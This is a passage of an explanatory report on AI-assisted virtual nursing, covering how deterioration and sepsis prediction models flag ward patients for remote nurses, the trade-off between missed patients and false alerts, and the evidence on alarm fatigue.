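# Safety of AI-assisted virtual nursing: one remote nurse watching many patients through automated deterioration alerts

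## What a virtual nurse does and how an alert reaches one

A virtual nurse is a registered nurse who works away from the ward, sometimes in another city. She works with patients through their electronic records, cameras and screens in their rooms, and calls and messages to the staff beside them. In this report, the term always means a person, not software. The bedside nurse is on the ward and is responsible for the patient during the shift.

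Many hospitals also run software that estimates how likely each patient is to deteriorate, meaning to need intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die if nobody acts. In some hospitals, the software's alerts go first to a virtual nurse, who may cover dozens or hundreds of patients. Getting help to a deteriorating patient in time then depends on the software that sends the alert, the virtual nurse who receives it and the ward staff who respond.

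### Who sits where

*Virtual Nursing* (Sanford, Schuelke and Lee, 2023) describes the Virtual Integrated Care model, an early version of virtual nursing in the United States. The virtual nurse worked from a command centre off the ward. Patient rooms at two community hospitals had a wall-mounted camera, speakers, a large screen and a tablet, which the nurse used to teach patients, join doctors' rounds, coach junior staff and look out for safety problems.

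UCHealth, a hospital system in Colorado, runs a much larger operation called the Virtual Health Center, which opened in 2016 and serves 15 hospitals. The Colorado Sun describes rooms full of screens in an Aurora office park, where aides, nurses and physicians watch feeds from patient monitors, some of them hundreds of miles away.

The nurse at such a desk can read the vital signs, laboratory results and medications that the ward has entered in the record. She can also see some patients on live video. According to UCHealth (2024), the centre can use about 1,000 cameras, some mounted in the ceilings of newer rooms and others brought to the bedside by technicians. Staff tell the patient or family that the camera is on, and it normally stays on for six hours. In Healthcare IT News' *UCHealth slashes code blues up to 70% with telehealth technologies*, a manager recalls that before the cameras,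 the remote team worked by chat message and telephone and could not really see the patients, which she says caused a lot of friction.

A virtual nurse cannot feel whether a patient's skin is clammy, repeat a doubtful blood pressure, draw blood or start oxygen. A colleague in the room has to do these things, which is one reason the American Nurses Association holds that virtual nurses should support bedside staff and not replace them in staffing ratios.

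Virtual nurses' access to doctors also varies. Gorbenko (2026), in *Virtual Nursing Pilot in the Inpatient Setting*, studied a 35-bed surgical unit at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York where the virtual nurses could open the full record but could not message a doctor. If a patient asked something they could not answer, they messaged the bedside nurse, who messaged the doctor and relayed the reply. The delay this adds is a nuisance when a patient asks about going home, but it would be dangerous if the patient's blood pressure were falling.

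### Six jobs under one name

People use "virtual nursing" for at least six kinds of remote work, and the risks differ a good deal. (Technicians do some of the watching, so the name is loose in that respect as well.)

The most clerical of these jobs is admission and discharge. The virtual nurse appears on the screen, takes the patient's history or goes through the instructions for home, and fills in the record. *Virtual Nursing for the Care of Hospitalized Patients* (Muir, Maye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 880 bedside nurses who had virtual colleagues, and 45% named this use, second only to patient observation at 53%. Mistakes can happen in this work. At Mount Sinai, one man nearly left without learning to inject his blood thinner, and the staff found out only because his wife asked. But this is a different kind of error from overlooking a patient who is deteriorating. *Virtual nursing implementation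 and 30-day patient readmissions* compared 4,662 discharges by virtual nurses with 4,662 matched ordinary ones at nine hospitals, and found that 3.7% of the first group and 13.3% of the second were back in an emergency department within 30 days. A gap this wide suggests that the groups may have differed in ways the matching did not catch. Even taken at face value, good discharge results do not show whether anyone spots deterioration.

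Video monitoring for falls covers confused patients who may climb out of bed or pull out a tube. Lianhe Zaobao's *中央医院推出虚拟看护 保障高风险住院患者安全* reports on a pilot at Singapore General Hospital in which a mobile device uses image recognition to track the patient's movements. When the patient moves outside a set range, a remote nurse opens a video call within seconds to calm them and tells the ward nurse to check on them. Twelve nurses take turns watching the screens.

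Telemetry, which tracks patients' heart rhythms, is an older form of remote monitoring. A transmitter sends the patient's heart trace to a bank of screens, where a monitor watcher, who may be a technician or a nurse, responds to alarms. An alarm is a sound or light from a device measuring the patient, such as a heart monitor, whereas an alert comes from software that estimates the patient's risk. According to UCHealth's *What is the Virtual Health Center?*, one of its telemetry technicians can watch up to 42 patients, over four times as many as when the monitoring was done inside each hospital. The supervision ratio is the number of patients one remote watcher is responsible for at a time.

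In a tele-ICU, remote nurses and doctors watch intensive care patients in several hospitals. UCHealth's tele-ICU service as a whole covers up to 144 patients at a time. Semuels (2026) reports in *Inside the Troubling Rise of TeleICUs* that hospitals short of money are turning to remote critical-care doctors, and that experts say care can suffer.

Home monitoring relies on wearable devices and covers conditions such as heart failure and chronic lung disease. There is no bedside nurse, so the remote nurse has to act through the patient, the family or an ambulance crew.

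This report covers the review of deterioration alerts, mainly on general wards. The nurse works through a list that software has drawn up and looks closely only at the patients on it, so she does not watch anyone continuously. UCHealth's programme of this kind follows more than 2,000 patients a day, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UCHealth expands virtual sepsis monitoring*.

Few studies have examined this job directly, so much of the evidence has to come from telemetry, tele-ICUs and alerts that go straight to the ward. These resemble virtual nursing in that each watcher has many patients and many signals turn out to mean nothing. But an intensive care patient has continuous monitoring and a nurse a few steps away, while on a general ward, as a UCHealth physician points out, staff may give fluids for low blood pressure and not measure it again for four hours.

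### One patient, from measurement to treatment

Mr Hale, an invented patient, is 68 and had a bowel operation two days ago. At 2:00 a.m. a nursing assistant finds him breathing 24 times a minute, with a pulse of 112, a mild fever and slightly low blood pressure. None of these readings is alarming by itself. She enters them in the record at 2:15.

An early warning system is any software or scoring rule that uses a patient's data to estimate their risk of deterioration. The simplest kind, the early warning score, gives each vital sign points based on how far it is from normal and adds them up. Other systems are statistical models that also use data such as laboratory results and medications. UCHealth uses four tools together: the Shock Index, which compares heart rate with blood pressure; a Respiratory Distress Index; and two models from Epic, which makes its record software. One Epic model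 predicts deterioration in general, and the other predicts sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. UCHealth's data scientists have also added their own algorithms.

At 2:16 Mr Hale's score crosses the threshold and an alert appears on the virtual nurse's list, below several others. She opens it at 2:24. The record shows that his pulse was 84 at supper and that his white cell count has risen since yesterday. She switches on the camera and sees that he is restless and breathing fast. She then decides whether the alert needs action. If it does, she can contact the bedside staff or call out a special team in the hospital, as The Colorado Sun (2023) describes the routine at UCHealth.

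The virtual nurse telephones the bedside nurse, who is busy with another patient and reaches Mr Hale at 2:36. The bedside nurse repeats the measurements, finds his belly hard and painful, starts oxygen and calls the rapid response team, the staff who come when a ward patient is getting worse. By 2:50 they have drawn blood and started fluids and antibiotics. This is fifty minutes after the assistant took his pulse, and the software accounted for one minute of that time.

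UCHealth's *Artificial intelligence and human skill combine to help patients avoid ICU* describes a bedside nurse who had spent the morning mainly with another patient when the remote centre noticed that a man in her care was breathing rapidly and that his oxygen saturation had dropped to 86% (below 90% is a warning sign). She found an abnormal heartbeat, gave him more oxygen and corrected his low potassium and magnesium, and he went home the next day. Hospitals pick successes for their own websites, but the story shows what the arrangement is for. Another argument for it is that remote staff get more practice with sepsis. A bedside nurse may care for a patient with sepsis every month or two, whereas the centre, according to UCHealth, sees several sepsis alerts an hour.

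### Where the patient can be missed

Missed deterioration can arise at four points in this chain.

The software may never flag Mr Hale, perhaps because the assistant is late with her round or his numbers stay just under the threshold. Without an alert, the virtual nurse has no reason to look at him. The relevant measure is sensitivity, the share of patients who deteriorate that the system flags beforehand.

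The alert may go unopened for too long. The risk of this depends partly on how many other alerts are waiting and how many of those are worth opening. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that concern a patient who does deteriorate. When it is low, the nurse spends most of her shift on patients who would have been fine, and she may start responding more slowly or less often, which is called alert fatigue. A hospital can lower the alert threshold to catch more patients like Mr Hale, but this will usually also produce more alerts about patients who are in no danger.

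The nurse may open the alert promptly but wrongly dismiss it. A fast pulse after surgery can have causes other than deterioration, such as pain or a walk to the toilet, and the nurse has to judge the cause without examining the patient.

A virtual nurse may also report a patient's deterioration correctly, but nobody acts in time. The bedside nurse may be busy, plan to check on the patient later, or be unable to reach the surgeon. UCHealth changed its rules in about 2023 to address this delay. If the remote team sees repeated warning signs within 60 minutes, it may now call the rapid response team without first discussing the patient with the ward. UCHealth reports that dispatches of the rapid response team then rose by 25% and transfers to a higher level of care fell by 8%, though it gives no comparison with hospitals that kept the old rule.

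A virtual nurse's mistake matters more when nobody else has received the alert. If the ward gets it too, a bedside nurse may catch the mistake. The Colorado Sun reported that most alarms in UCHealth's sepsis programme were silenced locally and handled in Aurora. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, remote nurses also review alerts before the ward hears of them. This spares bedside nurses many interruptions, but the ward may never learn of an alert that the virtual nurse dismisses.

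### How common it is in 2026

The American Organization for Nursing Leadership surveyed 867 nurse leaders from 363 US hospitals in February 2026 (AONL, 2026). About 40% said their organisation was implementing virtual nursing, another 14% said theirs was investing in it, and 15% said theirs was piloting it. Uptake was higher in systems with more than 20 hospitals (48%) than in those with five or fewer (33%).

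These figures are probably higher than the national ones, since 70% of the hospitals held Magnet status, a credential for nursing quality that most American hospitals lack. They also don't show how many hospitals have virtual nurses review deterioration alerts, because the survey had no category for it. Early identification of deterioration appears only in a written comment. Among leaders with a programme in place, 56% said it had clearly helped with discharge, 54% with admissions, 46% with patient monitoring or sitting, and 34% with safety and quality. These answers are opinions, and leaders further from the ward were more positive. A benefit for clinical workload was reported by 82% of chief nurses, compared with 54% of nurse managers.

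UCHealth's *Creating space and time for the art of nursing* (2026) reports that virtual nurses at the large health system completed 80,000 admissions in fiscal year 2026. The system's virtual ICU started 4,500 rapid response calls, about 12 a day and 27% of all such calls there. The centre also called 95.4% of inpatient sepsis alerts. "Alert" here seems to mean the call that starts treatment, not the software's notice. Telemetry technicians, who are not nurses, handled over 13 million alarms from an average of 850 patients at a time. That is roughly 42 alarms per patient per day, so a technician watching the maximum of 42 patients would average more than one a minute.

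These are activity counts reported by UCHealth itself, and they do not show that the arrangement is safe. The remote team started 27% of rapid response calls, but that figure does not show whether the team had missed the patients in the other 73% or ward staff had simply acted first. UCHealth's figures for lives saved depend on estimates of what would have happened otherwise. In 2023 its chief virtual nursing officer estimated that the sepsis alert system saved 375 lives a year, and by July 2024 UCHealth was reporting about 1,000 "saves" a year, which it attributed partly to extending the programme across the system. Judging safety would require knowing how many patients deteriorated without an alert, how long alerts went unanswered, and what happened to patients whose alerts a nurse dismissed, none of which the yearly figures include.

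## How the software chooses whom to flag, and whom it misses

The list of patients that a virtual nurse reviews may come from a risk model, which recalculates every patient's score from the electronic record every 15 minutes or every hour, or from a monitoring system that continuously reads sensors on or near the patient. Either can miss a patient who is getting worse. How often this happens depends partly on the quality of the data and partly on how high the hospital sets the alert threshold.

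### Scores from the electronic record

The National Early Warning Score, now in its second version, NEWS2, can be worked out on paper. It gives points for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, use of extra oxygen, systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. The total runs from 0 to 20, and English hospitals step up care at 3, 5 and 7. Mr Hale, the invented patient in the previous section, would score about 6 at 2:00 a.m., with two points each for his breathing and pulse and one each for his fever and blood pressure. NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. It also scores each set of readings separately, so a pulse that has climbed from 84 to 112 since supper earns the same points as one that has been 112 all week.

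Statistical models use more of the record. Epic's current sepsis model uses age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' charted assessments, medications, procedures and earlier use of care (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). It combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it, and gives every patient a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Epic's Deterioration Index predicts death, transfer to intensive care or resuscitation. According to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (2021), Epic had not made the index's structure or parameters public.

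A score triggers an alert when it crosses a threshold set by the hospital. Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses a Deterioration Index of 60 or more, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*.

The weak point of all these scores is that they depend on what staff have entered, and when, so a score calculated 15 minutes ago can rest on readings that are several hours old. The nursing assistant took Mr Hale's vital signs at 2:00 and charted them at 2:15. If she had finished her round first and charted everything at 3:00, the model would have recalculated his score at 2:15, 2:30 and 2:45 from the pulse of 84 he had at supper.

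Even intensive care records have large gaps. Sadanandan (2026), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, trained a model on past records from one American hospital and filled gaps by carrying vital signs forward for up to four hours and routine laboratory results for up to 24. Every sample in the test data still lacked at least 55% of its possible values over the 48 hours before the prediction. The written notes also had a timing problem, because the database records when someone filed a note, not when they observed the patient.

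### Continuous readings from sensors

Sensors remove the wait for someone to take and chart a measurement. Ramaiah Memorial Hospital in Bengaluru, India, put sensor sheets under the mattresses on its general wards, where staff had previously checked patients every four hours. Lakshman, Gopal and Khurdi (2025) explain in *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System* that the sheets pick up tiny vibrations from the patient's heartbeat and breathing, which software turns into estimates of pulse, breathing rate and systolic blood pressure. Measuring oxygen saturation and temperature still requires a device that touches the patient.

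The hospital's system has three tiers of alert. A pulse above 120 triggers the mildest, a pulse above 130 the next, and a pulse of 140 or more the most serious. The reading has to stay out of range for a set period, so a single odd value does not trigger an alert. After an alert in either of the lower tiers, the system sends no more alerts for three hours unless the patient reaches a higher tier. The most serious alert repeats every ten minutes as long as the readings stay bad.

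Sensors can also miss or misread a patient's vital signs. Movement can mask the vibrations that a mattress sensor needs, and the sensor cannot measure a patient who is sitting in a chair. A loose oxygen clip can give a falsely low reading. In Bengaluru, low oxygen saturation accounted for 82% of all alerts in the patients' last 24 hours of monitoring, and about half of the patients who went home without deteriorating had at least one such alert. Some of these patients were probably short of oxygen for a while and others probably had a badly placed clip, but the alert counts cannot distinguish between the two.

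Readings taken at home can be even odder. *Clinical acuity and National Early Warning Scores (NEWS2) of remotely monitored patients* (Scott, Winterborn and colleagues, 2026) studied English "virtual wards", which treat people at home who would otherwise be in hospital. Patients took their own measurements up to three times a day. After the researchers removed implausible values, the data still included an oxygen saturation of 50% and a temperature of 30°C, both more likely to be errors than true readings.

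Patients also take the equipment off. Rostam Niakan Kalhori, Haghi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems*, cite a finding that only 16% of ward patients stayed connected to their monitors for a full 72-hour study. Their review of 43 electronic warning systems found that developers report system failures poorly, so it is hard to know how often the software misses a sick patient because of a gap in the readings.

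Cameras can produce alerts too. In the Singapore General Hospital pilot, however, those alerts concern restless patients who may fall, not worsening illness.

### What a lower threshold costs

The formula for positive predictive value is:

positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

The number of true alerts is the number of patients who will deteriorate multiplied by the sensitivity. The number of false alerts is the number of patients who will not deteriorate multiplied by (1 − specificity), where specificity is the share of those patients whom the software does not flag.

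In a hypothetical hospital, 20 of 1,000 ward patients will deteriorate. At a high alert threshold, the software has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 97%, so it flags 10 of the 20 and 3% (about 29) of the other 980. If the hospital lowers the threshold, sensitivity might rise to 80% and specificity fall to 88%. The software would then flag 16 of the 20 and about 118 of the others.

| Invented example | High threshold | Low threshold |
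|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50% | 80% |
| Specificity | 97% | 88% |
| True alerts | 10 | 16 |
| False alerts | about 29 | about 118 |
| All alerts | about 39 | about 134 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 12% |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 10 | 4 |

At the lower threshold, the software finds six more patients and produces about 94 more alerts, or roughly 16 for each extra patient. With a given model, missing fewer patients means more work for the nurse. Some hospitals set the threshold according to how many alerts their staff can handle, so staffing also determines how many patients the software misses.

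False alerts outnumber true ones here mainly because deterioration is rare. If 100 of the 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate, the same software at the high threshold would give 50 true alerts and 27 false ones, a positive predictive value of 65%. So a hospital can't assume that a predictive value measured in sicker patients will apply to its own wards.

The Bengaluru wards show the same trade-off with real patients. Lakshman and colleagues followed 905 people, of whom 38 went to intensive care and 867 went home. The tiered system produced at least one alert for 37 of the 38 in their last 24 hours on the ward, a sensitivity of 97%. But it also produced at least one for 664 of the 867, so only about 5% of the patients with an alert were deteriorating. Applied to the same readings, simple limits like those on intensive care monitors would have caught all 38 but set off alarms for 863 of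 the 867. A conventional early warning score, calculated every few hours, would have flagged only 162 of the 867 but missed 20 of the 38.

Lakshman and colleagues also report that the tiered system's first alert came on average almost 19 hours before the transfer to intensive care. But they counted back no further than 24 hours, and deteriorating patients averaged 37 alerts in that time, so the first would often have come early in the window whether or not it was a real warning. Staff were also using the system during the study, and its alerts may have prompted some of the transfers that count as successes. Even patients who went home averaged 14 alerts in their last day. Across all 905 patients the average was about 15, so a nurse covering 100 such patients would get roughly one alert a minute.

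### Epic's Deterioration Index

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six ward scores by running them all on the records of 362,926 stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals between 2019 and 2023. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on the ward or went from the ward to intensive care. The table gives three of the scores, each at a lower and a higher threshold. NEWS is the first version of the English score, and eCART is a commercial machine-learning model.

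| Score and threshold | Stays flagged | Deteriorations caught | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index, 41 | 33.5% | 82.0% | 31 hours |
| Deterioration Index, 54 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
| NEWS, 5 | 31.8% | 84.2% | 31 hours |
| NEWS, 7 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| eCART, 94 | 20.3% | 83.8% | 22 hours |
| eCART, 97 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |

Raising the threshold of Epic's index from 41 to 54 would reduce the number of flagged stays by more than 83,000, but it would increase the number of deteriorations with no prior flag from 3,008 to 7,726. The researchers counted these missed patients as having zero warning time when they calculated the median warning of one hour.

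Some of the researchers have ties to the company behind eCART, which is a reason for caution about its first-place ranking. Those ties don't explain why NEWS, which anyone can use and calculate by hand, also did better than Epic's index. Rapid response nurses at four of the hospitals were receiving alerts at the time, so some of the apparent false alerts may have been for patients whom the nurses helped early enough to prevent a transfer.

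More recently, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies of the Deterioration Index with 542,983 patients. The pooled area under the curve (AUC) was 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own tests. AUC is the chance that a patient who deteriorates has a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But the studies date from 2021 to 2024, and Yale supplied two-thirds of the patients, so the review adds less to the earlier comparison than its size suggests. Another of the studies, from San Diego, found that a threshold of 60, the same as Vanderbilt's, had a sensitivity of 30% and a positive predictive value of 16%.

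Rare events are a problem even for better models. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reported a sensitivity of 51.8% and a positive predictive value of 9.0% at the lower threshold, compared with 38.6% and 14.2% at the higher threshold.

### Epic's sepsis model, old and new

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model in 2021 and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases with a positive predictive value of 12%. A 2023 study of nine hospitals found AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72.

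The model's use of antibiotic orders as an input was part of the problem. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards is little use as a warning. When a Michigan team in 2024 counted only the scores from before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

Version 2 of the sepsis model came out in 2022, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat version 1 at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. Most patients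 it flagged still did not have sepsis. Over 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

The threshold score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected, or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before it could give one. They made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. If they are counted as missed, the model flagged only about 42% of all sepsis cases in advance at Michigan, where the excluded share was highest. Most of the excluded patients would have been in the emergency department, where doctors were probably already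 treating them, so the gap matters less to a virtual nurse who covers the wards.

The sepsis model works less well on the wards and in intensive care than in the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals without sending alerts to staff. Its AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They suggest that ward and intensive care patients are more uniformly ill, which makes it harder to tell who will develop sepsis. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases overall, and 11% of flagged patients had sepsis. Under two other standard definitions of sepsis, about 6% to 7% of flagged patients had it.

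### Flagged patients and repeated alerts

Most of these figures count each patient once, however many alerts that patient sets off, but the virtual nurse may have to deal with every alert. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) counted both ways in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested the standard form of version 2, without local retraining, on 31,951 visits to three hospitals near Boston.

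The first analysis used each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for those who developed sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. Of the flagged patients, 14.5% had sepsis, or about six false alerts for each true one. The second analysis covered each stay hour by hour and measured how often sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. The positive predictive value fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Both analyses are valid, but the first suits a nurse who reviews each patient once and keeps a watch list, while the second is closer to the work of a nurse who has to judge every new alert.

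Sadanandan's intensive care model predicts each hour whether a patient will die, start drugs to raise blood pressure or go on a ventilator within the next 24 hours. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 26.6% of the hours that were followed by such an event, with a precision (positive predictive value) of 25.1%, or about three false alerts for each true one. Because one patient could contribute many of these hours and the model might flag only some of them, it may have flagged more than 26.6% of the affected patients at least once. Sadanandan tested the model only on past records from a single hospital, so how it would perform elsewhere is unknown.

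Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for a few hours. Wong and colleagues recommend this and found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early alert that looked false, and muting then hid the alerts nearer the onset. Muting does little harm if the nurse keeps an eye on the patient after the first alert, but if she dismisses that alert, the patient may stay off her list for eight critical hours.

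### Patients who are never flagged

If the assistant had counted 20 breaths a minute instead of 24, and a pulse of 108 instead of 112, Mr Hale's NEWS2 would be about 3 instead of 6. On a ward where alerts start at 5, he would not appear on the virtual nurse's list, even though his belly would be just as hard and painful. His record would not mention these symptoms because nobody would have examined him yet.

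A virtual nurse can correct many false alerts by looking at the record or switching on the camera, but she cannot catch a patient the software misses, because he never appears on her list. Faster review, better training or a second virtual nurse would not help him as long as every virtual nurse works from the same list. He depends on the bedside nurse's own rounds and judgement, or on a relative who notices that something is wrong.

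The arrangement may also weaken that protection. Edelson and colleagues warn that tools which fail to detect deterioration can give staff a "false sense of security". A bedside nurse who knows that a remote team is reviewing alerts may take a night without them as a sign that her patients are well. False alerts can also do harm, because each call about a patient who is fine takes her away from others who may need her.

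The software misses many patients who deteriorate. At Yale, Epic's index did not flag 18% to 46% of deteriorating patients in advance, depending on the threshold. In the study near Boston, 38% of sepsis cases had no alert in the eight hours before onset.

For patients at home, who have no bedside nurse, the closest evidence comes from the English virtual wards. Scott and colleagues analysed 2,533 admissions, 177 of which ended in a return to hospital. NEWS2 predicted these returns barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55 for both the first score and the highest. About a third of patients with a score reached 5 or more at some point, though only 7% of all admissions ended in a return to hospital. Nine patients died, and of the eight who had a score, six never reached 5.

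These results don't prove that the wards overlooked anyone. The researchers had no data on extra oxygen or consciousness and assumed both were normal, which would make some scores too low. Staff also visited many of the patients, and the wards' own alerts were based on limits for individual vital signs, not on NEWS2. Some patients may have gone back to hospital for reasons that wouldn't show up in any vital sign.

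A further 1,746 admissions, 41% of those eligible, had no readings in the system. Older and frailer patients were more likely to be in this group. The main reason seems to be that staff did not give the equipment to people who could not use it or who already had regular visits. A nurse who relied only on the remote readings would have had no information about these patients.

None of these studies measured whether unflagged patients waited longer for help because the remote nurse reviewed only flagged ones. To find out, researchers would have to compare how quickly unflagged patients were treated before and after a hospital introduced remote review, or on wards with and without it. A hospital can start by checking its existing records of ward deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care to see whether each patient had been on the remote nurse's list beforehand, and for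 how long.

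## Why nurses respond less as alerts accumulate

When the software flags a patient, the virtual nurse still has to open the alert and take it seriously. If she responds slowly or stops responding, people usually blame alert fatigue, but they use that term for three different problems. The nurse may have learned that the alerts are usually wrong, she may have more of them than she can get through, or her attention may have faded after hours at a screen. In each case nobody acts on the alert, but the remedies differ because a rest break doesn't make alerts more accurate and better software doesn't restore a tired nurse's concentration.

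Most of the measurements come from bedside nurses and from alarms on heart and oxygen monitors, not alerts from risk software. The evidence on remote nurses consists mainly of an alarm count from Arizona and interviews from Cornwall, neither of which measured how quickly the nurses responded.

### Alarm counts

*Physiologic Monitoring Alarm Load on Medical/Surgical Floors of a Community Hospital* (Gross, Dahl and Nielsen, 2011) reports alarm counts from 79 continuously monitored general ward beds in Arizona. Two experienced nurses in a remote centre saw only the most serious class of alarm, such as a dangerous heart rhythm, a severe drop in oxygen saturation or a pause in breathing of more than 30 seconds. Patients still averaged 16 of these a day. At 80% occupancy, that is about 42 an hour, or one roughly every three minutes for each nurse. The nurses also made virtual rounds and reviewed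 test results and discharge plans.

A small number of patients produced most of this load. The median patient set off 4.4 serious alarms a day, and if every patient had matched that rate, the nurses would have had about 12 an hour between them. The monitors also stored lower-priority alarms without showing them to the nurses. Including those, each patient averaged 96 alarms a day, so the nurses would have had about 250 an hour if the monitors had shown them all.

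Researchers then checked 354 of the serious alarms, from 30 patients, against the stored traces. They judged 34% to be true, meaning that the patient really had stopped breathing for a while or had a very fast pulse. Many true alarms still required no action from the nurses. In a separate observation at the same centre, the monitors caused about 30% of the interruptions to the nurses' work. Only 20% of those interruptions were real and clinically meaningful and led to some action, which could be as small as asking someone to put a patient's oxygen back on.

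Gross and Nielsen concluded that better alarm limits would control the load. Raising the limit for a fast pulse from 120 to 130, for example, would have removed 52% of those alarms, but they had not yet worked out how many deteriorating patients the higher limit would miss. Both worked for Philips, which made the monitors. Their conclusion suits the company, though the alarm counts do not reflect well on it.

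Alarms can be even more frequent on children's wards. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* reports up to 152 alarms per child per day, with as few as 1% of them clinically important.

### Learning that alarms are usually wrong

A nurse who answers an alarm twenty times and finds nothing has good reason to expect the next one to be false. In laboratory experiments, people who hear many false alarms soon start to ignore alarms or respond more slowly. This pattern was described in a 1995 experiment as probability matching, which means that people answer an alarm about as often as they expect it to be right. This saves effort, but it is dangerous when they can't tell real alarms from false ones. If 10% of alarms are real and a nurse answers a random 10%, she will catch one emergency in ten on average.

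In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in serious incidents involving alarms, but there was little evidence from hospitals that it existed. In 2015 Bonafide, Lin and colleagues tested for it at a children's hospital in Philadelphia in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. They put up to six cameras in each patient's room and filmed 36 bedside nurses for 210 hours. For each potentially serious alarm that went off while no clinician was in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window. They also counted how many alarms needing no action the same child had set off in the previous two hours.

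On the general ward, 99% of the alarms about a child's condition needed no action. Faulty readings were only part of the reason, since 39% of the alarms described the child's condition correctly. Of the 266 heart rate alarms, 87% were correct but none required action, so more accurate sensors would not have made them useful.

The table gives the time within which nurses had answered half, three-quarters and nine-tenths of the alarms.

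| Unit, and alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Alarms timed | 50% answered within | 75% answered within | 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 18.6 min |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 22.5 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 32.0 min |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 25.0 min |
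| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 44.6 min |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, responses slowed consistently as useless alarms increased. On the ward, the median response time was shortest after the largest number of useless alarms, but a quarter of the alarms in that group went unanswered for almost an hour or longer. These long waits matter more for safety than the median, because one of those alarms may be for a child in real trouble.

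Nurses could respond more slowly as alarms accumulate because they have learned to disregard them, but there are other possible explanations. A nurse who is busy with another patient responds late even if she takes the alarm seriously. Slow responses may also cause alarms to accumulate, since a loose oxygen probe keeps setting them off until someone fixes it. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were, and they claim only that alarm fatigue could explain the result. They also cite a study of adults recovering from orthopaedic surgery, in which nurses took longer to respond to the patients with the most alarms.

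Bonafide's group later filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on a medical unit, in a study summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). Becker's Hospital Review reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), response times depended on factors other than the alarms, including how long the nurse had been working, how many patients she had and how serious the child's condition was. This looks more like nurses using what they know about each child to decide which alarms can wait than like general numbness.

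These times do not apply directly to a virtual nurse. In the 2015 study, the message on the nurse's phone gave a room number and the word "monitor", and she had to walk there to learn more. A virtual nurse can open the record in seconds, so she can check a doubtful alert more easily. But she receives alerts about many more patients, and may never learn what happened to the patients whose alerts she dismissed. If she remembers only a long run of alerts that turned out not to matter, she has little reason to change her opinion of them.

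Nurses who have learned to disregard alerts would respond more if a higher share of alerts were worth acting on (a higher positive predictive value). Telling them to be more vigilant means asking them to forget what they have correctly learned, which is that many alerts don't need action.

### More alerts than a nurse can get through

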